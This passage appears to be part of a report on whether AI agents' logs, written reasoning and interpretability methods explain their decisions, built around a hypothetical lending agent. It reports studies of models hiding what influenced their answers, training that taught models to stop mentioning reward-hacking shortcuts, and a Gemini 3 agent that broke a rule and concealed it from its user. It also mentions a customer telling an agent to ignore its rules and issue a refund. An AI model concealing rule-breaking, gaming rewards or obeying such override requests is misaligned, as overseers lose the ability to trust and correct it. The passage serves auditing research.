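Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the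 hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is a poor sign that the reasoning includes what changed the answer.

Young's own study covered 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, and a language model used as a judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Young also scored the cases with a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

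| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

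The two methods differ most on the professor hint. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes a keyword search, but may fail with a judge who checks whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An auditor would face the same problem with the loan if the agent had written "the applicant lives in district X" and then discussed only the debt ratio. People could reasonably disagree about whether the agent had disclosed the influence of the address.

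Results also vary with the wording of the hint. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Young also reports that Cornish and Rogers tested the same model on logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The rise from 25 per cent in 2025 to about 70 per cent in 2026 therefore does not show a trend, and neither number should be applied to a lending agent.

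An agent also gets most of its information from outside the question. The hints in these studies were part of the question, whereas the lending agent found the address in a file that a tool had returned. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. The study asked 15 open-weight models for views on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

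Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's preference stated a decision to tailor the answer. The rate of disclosure was lower for every model when the evidence came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. It was also lower for every model when the evidence was raw material. All 15 models had their lowest rate when raw material came from a tool, as in the loan case, where the address appeared without comment in a retrieved file.

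This study provides weaker evidence about causes than the hint test does. Gema and colleagues included only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but an answer could still match the user's preference by chance. Two judges from different companies also disagreed on a fair number of individual transcripts, although both found the same gaps.

Asking for disclosure did not solve the problem. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between undisclosed influence from tools and from user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message increased. A lender that adds "explain all the factors you relied on" to its system prompt may therefore get a longer explanation that is no more complete.

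Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to read transcripts and score how far each answer catered to the user. It reached 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 0.019 when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when a tool had returned the evidence.

Researchers have found similar failures in prompts without planted hints, so the problem isn't limited to that artificial setup. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving reasoning for each answer. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and something other than the facts probably influenced the answers.

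*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning was nearly as similar in pairs with opposite answers as in pairs with matching answers, and usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed along with its answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that a hint can change the role of the reasoning even when it doesn't change the answer. In 37 of 100 examples, the model's answer already matched the hint before the hint was added. Adding it still sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the result.

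The view survives these tests best as a claim about warning signs. If the agent's reasoning had cited the applicant's district, the lender would have had an excellent reason to investigate. Reasoning that doesn't mention the district is much weaker evidence that the district played no part. Suppose the address decided 100 of every 1,000 refusals, and the reasoning disclosed this in 70 per cent of those cases. The lender would find 70 of them by reading, and the other 30 would be among the 930 refusals whose reasoning looked clean. If the disclosure rate were 20 per cent, there would be 80 among 980. A monitor that reads every transcript can be useful at either rate, but an applicant with a clean-looking refusal could not tell whether the address had decided it.

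### When training reaches the reasoning

Disclosure rates can also change during training, sometimes unintentionally. Developers often train models by rewarding successful answers, and models sometimes learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. If developers also penalise shortcuts that appear in the written reasoning, a model can avoid that penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

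Google found an example while preparing Gemini 4 Argon, its 2026 model. In a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

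Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google also compared a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the first run. That run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the percentages are weak evidence about Gemini 4 Argon itself.

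Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes several incidents. Redwood Research argues that the incidents make it harder to judge the company's current models, because a reader may see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude from the reasoning that it was unintentional. Later models could also inherit the problem if Anthropic starts their training with text from the affected models. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic currently puts little weight on written reasoning when arguing that its models are safe.

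None of this history appears in a deployer's logs. The lender's records give the model's version number, but only the provider knows whether that version's reasoning was ever penalized during training.

### Reasons written after the decision

When the lender asks the agent why it refused the loan, the model processes the conversation as new input and writes a reply without looking up a stored record of the earlier computation. Like a human auditor, it has the application, the policy and the model's earlier output to work from. It may not have its earlier reasoning unless the lender's software sends it back. The model can therefore easily produce an explanation that cites section 4.2 from the documents alone. Researchers can sometimes check such an explanation against the computation inside the network, but Jia and Mu note that this remains laborious and limited to individual examples.

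Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, give unusually exact figures on reasons that came after the fact. They simulated groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent wrote an action and a one-sentence reason. The software then estimated from the model's output how likely the model was to choose each option, and picked the action to carry out at random according to those probabilities. An agent could therefore write a reason for dismissing an alert that the software then escalated.

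In the runs where agents could read one another's reasons, 27.2 per cent of 92,874 decisions by ordinary agents came with a reason that contradicted the action the software had drawn (the study also planted some hostile agents). The software discarded the contradictory reason each time. In 11.0 per cent of decisions, the model then wrote a new reason to fit the action, and in the remaining 16.2 per cent, the field stayed empty. About 13 per cent of the reasons that reached other agents were therefore written after the decision to fit the action, and nothing in their wording would have shown this.

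Magistrali and Shani disclose the procedure and call the replacements post hoc justifications. The mismatch came from how they drew actions, so the rates do not apply to an ordinary agent. But many systems retry or repair outputs that fail a consistency check, and a log that keeps only the final version would not show this. A lender can avoid the problem by storing the rejected text and recording when each reason was written.

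Chance also limits how much can be explained by the reasons that Magistrali and Shani's software left unchanged. If a model is 55 per cent likely to dismiss an alert, the reason it gives for dismissing may describe a real consideration, but it cannot explain why that particular run ended in a dismissal. The lending agent ran at a temperature of 0.2, so chance could also have affected its decision in a close case.

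Models tend to mention less in the final answer, which the user sees, than in the reasoning before it. Young searched both for words that referred to the planted hint. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, acknowledged it in 93 per cent of reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. They may also have left it out because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. In either case, a reader with only the final answers would have missed most of the influence that was visible in the reasoning.

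*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* documents a case in which an agent's reasoning and its reply differed about the agent's own misconduct. The investigators ran an agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, its data science platform. The system prompt contained an explicit rule, and a tool returned something unexpected. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 identified the rule and noted that it could comply by declining the request. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its reply to the user. Its reasoning also covered the concealment and what an evaluator could observe.

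The investigators interpret the behaviour as a mild form of scheming, meaning that the model knowingly pursued a goal it should not have had. One tutorial agent is limited evidence for that conclusion. It is clearer that the agent's written reasoning conflicted with the account it gave its user, and this conflict is a reason to trust the reasoning over the account. Anyone who had asked only for the account would have received a plausible justification and no sign that the agent had broken a rule.

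### When the log holds only a summary

The investigators could compare the two texts because they had the reasoning. Many deployers don't have it, because Anthropic and OpenAI return at most a summary of their hosted models' reasoning. Google has also moved towards summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that summaries have replaced the detailed reasoning in AI Studio, the company's tool for building with its models. The developer had used the full text to catch misread instructions, and had found flaws stated more openly there than in the final answer. This is one person's impression, but it fits Young's figures.

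Anthropic has a different model summarize the reasoning, so when a summary omits something, the deployer cannot tell whether it was missing from the reasoning or dropped from the summary. Young, and Gema and colleagues, measured disclosure rates in open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. A deployer with only summaries will probably learn less than those rates suggest, because a brief summary is likely to omit some of what the reasoning disclosed.

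The written reasoning in the lender's log is one of these summaries. The original may have contained only the ratio, the policy and the refusal, or it may also have included a sentence about the applicant's district that the summariser left out as unimportant. Only the provider could check, and only if someone kept the original.

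## The view that the reason lies inside the network

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, would not consider the decision explained even if someone recovered the original reasoning. A log records the model's inputs and outputs. In the loan case, the inputs were the application, the credit file and the policy, and the outputs were some reasoning and a refusal. The log does not describe the steps by which the network computed the refusal.

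Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* argues that language models learn their strategies in training instead of being programmed with them directly. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and even a model's developers cannot simply read them. MYCIN's history tree explained its diagnoses because it recorded the steps that produced them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a record of its activations.

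### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since the model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results led to the answer 95.

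When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through a separate process, so its description need not match its method.

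The model's account justifies the answer, since anyone can carry the 1 and get 95, but it is not causally faithful, because the network used a different method. The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, that text might have been part of the cause.

### Finding and checking a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues looked for circuits in five steps:

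1. They trained a stand-in for part of the network. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the stand-in uses 30 million "features" instead. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing.
2. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activated them.
3. They ran the prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature pushed the others, and finally the answer, up or down. They call the resulting map an attribution graph. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in failed to reproduce.
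4. They removed the parts that contributed little and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They went back to the real model, suppressed or swapped groups of features, and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the stand-in and is only a hypothesis about the model itself. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model had gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered Sacramento.

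One of the addition features was also active in a less obvious setting, an academic citation, where it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a case closer to the lender's worry about a hidden tendency. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to exploit biases in the automatic scoring used during training. One such bias favoured poems followed by a second rhyme about the poem. Suppressing the features related to these biases cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to about 12 per cent. A lender's investigator could in principle do the same with features that respond to the applicant's district. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew roughly what hidden tendency the model had.

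### Turning activations into text

Tracing a circuit takes expert work on each prompt. A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Pan and colleagues introduced a version of this approach in 2024 for narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a model's system prompt. Several groups have extended it since late 2025.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. An oracle receives the activations in its input in place of ordinary words, followed by a question in plain English. To test the method on questions with known answers, they used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Other researchers had trained each copy to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not read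 it there. The oracle named the right word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three kinds of secret in the study, however, a method that used only text did better than the oracle.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a simple way to make the answers more reliable. In their version of the secret-word test, accuracy was 46.6 per cent. They then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left answers for only 19.4 per cent of the items, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. The method is therefore useful to an investigator who can accept having no answer about four times out of five.

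An investigator who asks the oracle whether the address mattered may also get a plausible yes because the question suggested it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. It trains two models together. The verbaliser receives the activation at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and is trained to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

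In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The trace would show that the answer differed from the tool's output, but not why. The verbaliser's text added a possible explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's result at the end.

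The researchers could also edit the description and turn it back into activations. When the model was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme in a poem, they changed the description to refer to a mouse and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, which suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

### How accurate the descriptions are

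This training does not require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser often invented details about the model's input, such as a historical source that the input did not mention. They advise reading the text for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the details of an explanation are true either. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in a published verbaliser's output, one at a time, to something false. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of the claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the score evidently depends mostly on the gist. Further training may not help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*,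 Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the standard method produced more unsupported details as training went on, although the text became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader could use such text to tell a true account from a false one. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it. The same model then produced up to eight false versions by altering one or two claims. Another language model judged which account was true, using only the verbaliser's text. The score was the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, so guessing would give 0.5.

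| What the judge read | Score with text from the wrong conversation | Score with the right text | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser's text | 0.563 | 0.615 | 12.0% |
| Transcript | 0.603 | 0.999 | 99.7% |

The first column of scores is above 0.5 because the wording of the accounts gave some answers away. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. With Gemma-3-12B, the verbaliser's text achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The text again conveyed the gist but lost the details, as the judge did much better, at 0.857, when it only had to tell which conversation the text described.

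Anyone could have answered those questions from the transcript alone. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript could not show. As in the hint tests on written reasoning, a run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to activations to detect one particular thing, found evidence of the hint's influence in both models, but the verbalisers never mentioned the hint.

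This result supports the view that evidence of the cause lies inside the network, but also shows that current translations can omit that evidence. A lender that read only the translation could miss the influence of the address. A probe might detect that influence, but only if someone had thought to look for it and had examples to train the probe on. Both models in the test are small, and verbalisers for larger models may do better.

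Another worry is that these methods might only reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and draw conclusions from it, as any reader of the transcript could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against this in the case of secret words. When three models tuned from the same original received identical text, the verbaliser produced a different answer for each. The verbaliser was trained only on the original model, so a lender that tunes an open-weight model might not need to train a new verbaliser.

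### Storing the activations, or computing them again

All these methods need activations, which deployers and providers rarely keep. The 80-layer network described earlier produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token, so an agent run of 100,000 tokens would produce about 131 gigabytes. A lender with a thousand such runs a day would need to store about 131 terabytes daily. These figures include only the values passed between layers, not the intermediate results within each layer.

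The activations usually don't need to be stored, because an investigator can recompute them by running the recorded tokens through the same weights (the model's learned parameters). In a standard language model, the activations at any token depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. The software may pick each next token at random, using the probabilities the model has computed, but a complete record shows which token it picked. The recomputed activations therefore match the originals, apart from small rounding differences. Recomputing them is also faster than the original run, because the network can process many tokens of a finished text at once.

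The weights also take up a lot of space, but every run can use the same copy. The weights of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with the dimensions above, take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, only slightly more than the activations from a single run of 100,000 tokens.

The record has to be exact, however. It must include the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the tool results, the hidden markers between messages and every token of the written reasoning. A summary of the reasoning is not enough, because the activations behind the refusal depend on the words the model actually wrote. The weights must also be the same version, including any later tuning.

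A lender that runs an open-weight model can meet these conditions by itself. With a hosted model, only the provider has the weights. If the provider kept no copy of the run, the lender would have to send back its own records, including any encrypted reasoning, and the provider would have to still have the old model and be able to decrypt the reasoning. An applicant, a court or an outside auditor would depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the model and the records.

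### What the methods miss

Coverage is the most obvious weakness. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method also does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, so it might show that the address fed into a refusal without showing why the model drew on the address. They warn that their methods would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit, so failing to find a computation is weak evidence that it is absent.

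Long runs make the problem worse. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a run of 100,000 tokens at one layer would take about 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which parts of a longer run to examine.

A defender of this view can reply that a partial account is enough to refute a false one. The researchers showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku had not added 36 and 59 in the way it described, without having to understand the whole model. Similarly, if suppressing the features for the applicant's district turned the refusal into an approval, the debt ratio could not be the whole reason. But a partial account cannot show that an explanation is complete. Finding a circuit for the debt ratio would not rule out another for the address, especially since Lindsey and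 colleagues saw several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt.

Lack of access is a serious objection for the lender, but it depends mostly on who controls the model. Anthropic used verbalisers to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, so a provider can apply them to its own models and could offer to do the same for disputed decisions. The applicant would then have to trust the provider's analysis as well as the lender's log.

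### When two analysts find different circuits

The analysis may also depend too much on the analyst. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using the single task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna".

Searching for the circuit behind this behaviour involves several choices, such as how to disable a component, how to score a candidate circuit and how high to set the threshold for accepting one. Mahale varied seven of these choices, taking every option from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the circuit's size and which part of the network (early, middle or late layers)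 contributed most.

Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of analyses, attributed the behaviour to the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5 per cent, attributed it to the late layers. Two competent analysts using the same software could therefore give an auditor contradictory accounts of the same behaviour.

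Some of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers dominated, the figure fell to 27.1 per cent. Using a single scoring method reduced it less, to 59.4 per cent. Two circuits typically shared 4 per cent of their connections and agreed little more than chance would predict on which sentences they completed correctly, so they were not simply different descriptions of one mechanism.

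The statements differed for about 27 per cent of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 42 per cent for randomly chosen circuits, so the search finds something real, and Mahale does not conclude that circuits are worthless. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. Its statements concern where a computation happens, whereas Lindsey and colleagues made claims about what particular features do and tested them by changing those features in the model. Two teams could draw different graphs of the Dallas prompt and still agree that swapping Texas for California changes the answer.

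Even so, Lindsey and colleagues also had to choose how to prune, group and label their features, and another team might have chosen differently. Tests on the real model involve choices too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) points out that which components look necessary for a sentence-completion task can depend on whether the test swaps the two names or changes the sentence template.

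Mahale proposes that companies be required to report what share of the defensible analyses support a claim, and to file the claim only if enough of them do. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80 per cent, and about half that share supported the most common statement about GPT-2. If a provider told the lender that "the debt-ratio circuit produced this refusal", the applicant would have little reason to rely on that explanation without such a figure.

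## The view that only an intervention shows the cause

Lindsey and colleagues trusted their account of the Dallas prompt mainly because a change they made inside the model altered the answer as they expected. On the view described here, only an intervention, meaning a deliberate change like this one, can establish a cause. The lender could also intervene outside the network by changing the application or a step of the run.

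### Two policies, one log

Suppose one lending agent declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, while another declines anyone with a postcode in a certain district, regardless of income. Both have learned to justify refusals by citing debt payments and section 4.2. The applicant has an income of £2,500, debt payments of £1,100 and a postcode in that district.

| Application | Income agent | Postcode agent |
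|---|---|---|
| As submitted | Declines | Declines |
| Income changed to £3,000 | Approves | Declines |
| Postcode changed to another district | Declines | Approves |

The two agents leave identical logs for the application as submitted, so the log can't show which one made the decision. Extra fields would not help unless they recorded activity inside the network, because both agents would produce the same values. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two incompatible explanations equally well.

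The lender's other files might help distinguish the two agents. The postcode agent would have declined people from the district who had low debts, and the income agent would have approved them. But the files may include no such people. Even if they do, the agent may be responding to something that tends to accompany the postcode, such as a particular local employer. Changing the postcode on one application and running it again doesn't depend on who applied.

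### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three levels. Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008) describes each level as requiring more detailed information than the one below it.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | How often has the agent declined applicants from this district? |
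| Doing (intervention) | How often would it decline if the lender put an address in this district on every application? |
| Imagining (counterfactual) | This applicant lives in the district and was declined. Would the agent have approved the same application with a different address? |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines these levels using structural causal models. In such a model, a function sets each variable's value from other variables and from background factors that vary at random. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. A counterfactual also keeps the background factors as they were in the actual case.

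One of their examples shows why the last two levels differ. A fair coin determines which patients receive a drug. In one possible world, a second coin determines who survives, and the drug does nothing. In another, the second coin divides the patients into two types: those who survive only with the drug and those who survive only without it. The medical records look the same in both worlds, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treatment and outcome. A randomised trial would not distinguish the worlds either, because in both, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. But a patient who took the drug and died would still have died without it in the first world, and would have survived without it in the second.

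Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that this situation is typical. For almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open, because another model matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something at the higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, and between the levels of seeing and doing there are no exceptions.

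The theorem still allows some conclusions about causes from records. Someone who knows part of the mechanism, such as which variables can affect which, can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Someone who knows the whole mechanism can answer any causal question, which is why MYCIN's full set of rules was enough to answer counterfactual ones. A language model's weights also specify its mechanism, but people can't read the answers from the weights and have to run the model instead.

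### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to agents that have done something wrong. In its main example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but it only carries out what the agent decided one step earlier.

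Shah treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent has a state, which consists of its system prompt, its tool descriptions and all the messages so far. It draws an action at random from the probabilities that the language model assigns in that state, and a tool returns an observation. At the end, a function supplied by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1. An investigator can intervene at any step in five ways:

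- draw the action again from the same model in the same state (resampling);
- force a particular action;
- replace what the tool returned, for example with a credit file that has a different address;
- edit the messages the agent has seen so far;
- use a different model from that step onwards.

The agent then makes all its later decisions again. Because chance affects those decisions, Shah runs the continuation many times and reports the change in the rate of bad outcomes, with a confidence interval.

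Shah's method for finding the step at fault is based on resampling, which gives the agent another try at a step without changing the situation. If the run often succeeds after another try at one step, the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do there.

When Shah resamples the order lookup, the agent also decides on the refund again, and this time it may refuse. The lookup then appears to have caused the refund even though it didn't. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which resampling still detectably changes the outcome. Shah tested this rule on an artificial three-step model in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the rule correctly identified that step.

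Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the lending agent wrongly refuses a loan only if it misreads the income and skips a check that would have caught the error. Correcting either mistake would prevent the refusal, so an investigator who tests each one separately could assign full blame to both. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It measures how much each step adds to the failure rate with and without the other steps, and averages the results.

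Shah tried this on an artificial model with two such steps and a third that did nothing. The published total implies that each of the two steps had a 30 per cent chance of going wrong on a fresh try. The calculation then runs as follows:

- With both steps free to vary, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time.
- With one step held at its recorded mistake, it fails 30 per cent of the time.
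- With both held, it always fails.

Holding the first step therefore adds 0.21 to the failure rate when the second is free and 0.70 when the second is held. The first step's share is the average, 0.455, and the second step's share is the same. Shah's estimates from repeated runs were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the third.

### A chain of four steps

Shah's rule deals with the complication by choosing among the affected steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, instead tries to remove it from the measurement, and uses a very small artificial run to show what happens. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

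- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that carries out the decision. It copies the retrieval's result with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is *w* times the retrieval's result plus (1 − *w*) times the tool call's result. With *w* = 0.5, each contributes half. In the recorded run, the four steps gave 0, 1, 1, 1, so the outcome was 1. The tool call copied the retrieval's result because the random number at that step, 0.770, was below 0.9.

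Suppose an investigator resamples a step and lets every later step use fresh randomness, as Shah does. Step 0 is a useless coin toss, so resampling it should have no effect. But the retrieval then runs again and returns 1 only half the time, and the tool call's result also averages 0.5. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, which gives step 0 an effect of −0.50. Resampling the retrieval produces the same averages and the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so collecting more data would never reveal a difference between them.

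Steps 2 and 3 also get identical scores. In both cases the retrieval stays at 1, and the new tool call copies it 90 per cent of the time. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the effect is −0.05.

Mahale instead resamples one step and reuses the recorded random numbers at all later steps. This follows the definition of a counterfactual, which holds the background factors of the actual case fixed. After a new toss at step 0, the retrieval receives the same random number and again returns 1. Nothing else changes, so the effect is exactly zero. After a new retrieval, the tool call still receives 0.770 and still copies the result. The outcome therefore equals what the new retrieval returns, which averages 0.5, so the effect is −0.50.

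| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, recorded randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The recorded numbers separate the retrieval from the coin tosses on this run, but not on every run. If the random number at step 3 had been 0.9 or higher, the tool call's value would have been the opposite of the retrieval's. One would always be 1 and the other 0, so the outcome would be 0.5 whatever the retrieval returned, and the retrieval would score exactly zero even though it is the decisive step. This happens on about one run in ten, and using fresh random numbers also gives zero on those runs.

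The cancellation is exact only because the two contributions are equal. When Mahale tried five other values of *w*, no exact zeros appeared. Mahale kept 0.5 because it was the worst case for the proposed method. A step with no influence always scores zero when the investigator reuses the recorded randomness, but the example shows that a step with influence can also score zero.

### Direct effects

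The effects so far are total effects, which include any changes a step caused by altering later steps. The investigator can measure a step's direct effect, which excludes those changes, by resampling the step and fixing every later step at its recorded action. If the investigator resamples the retrieval, the tool call stays at 1, and the outcome is 1 if the new retrieval returns 1 and 0.5 if it returns 0. The average outcome is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 of the total effect came through the tool call.

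In the runs where the total effect was zero, the direct effect still had a magnitude of 0.25. The retrieval pushed the outcome one way directly and the opposite way through the tool call. Something similar could happen with a lending agent if a document supported approval but also led a later checking step to raise a warning.

Opposing effects also make it risky to report the share of a step's influence that passed through later steps. Mahale gives a variant of the chain in which the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the part that passed through later steps is +0.40, or 133 per cent of the total. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before discovering the problem, which statisticians had described decades earlier.

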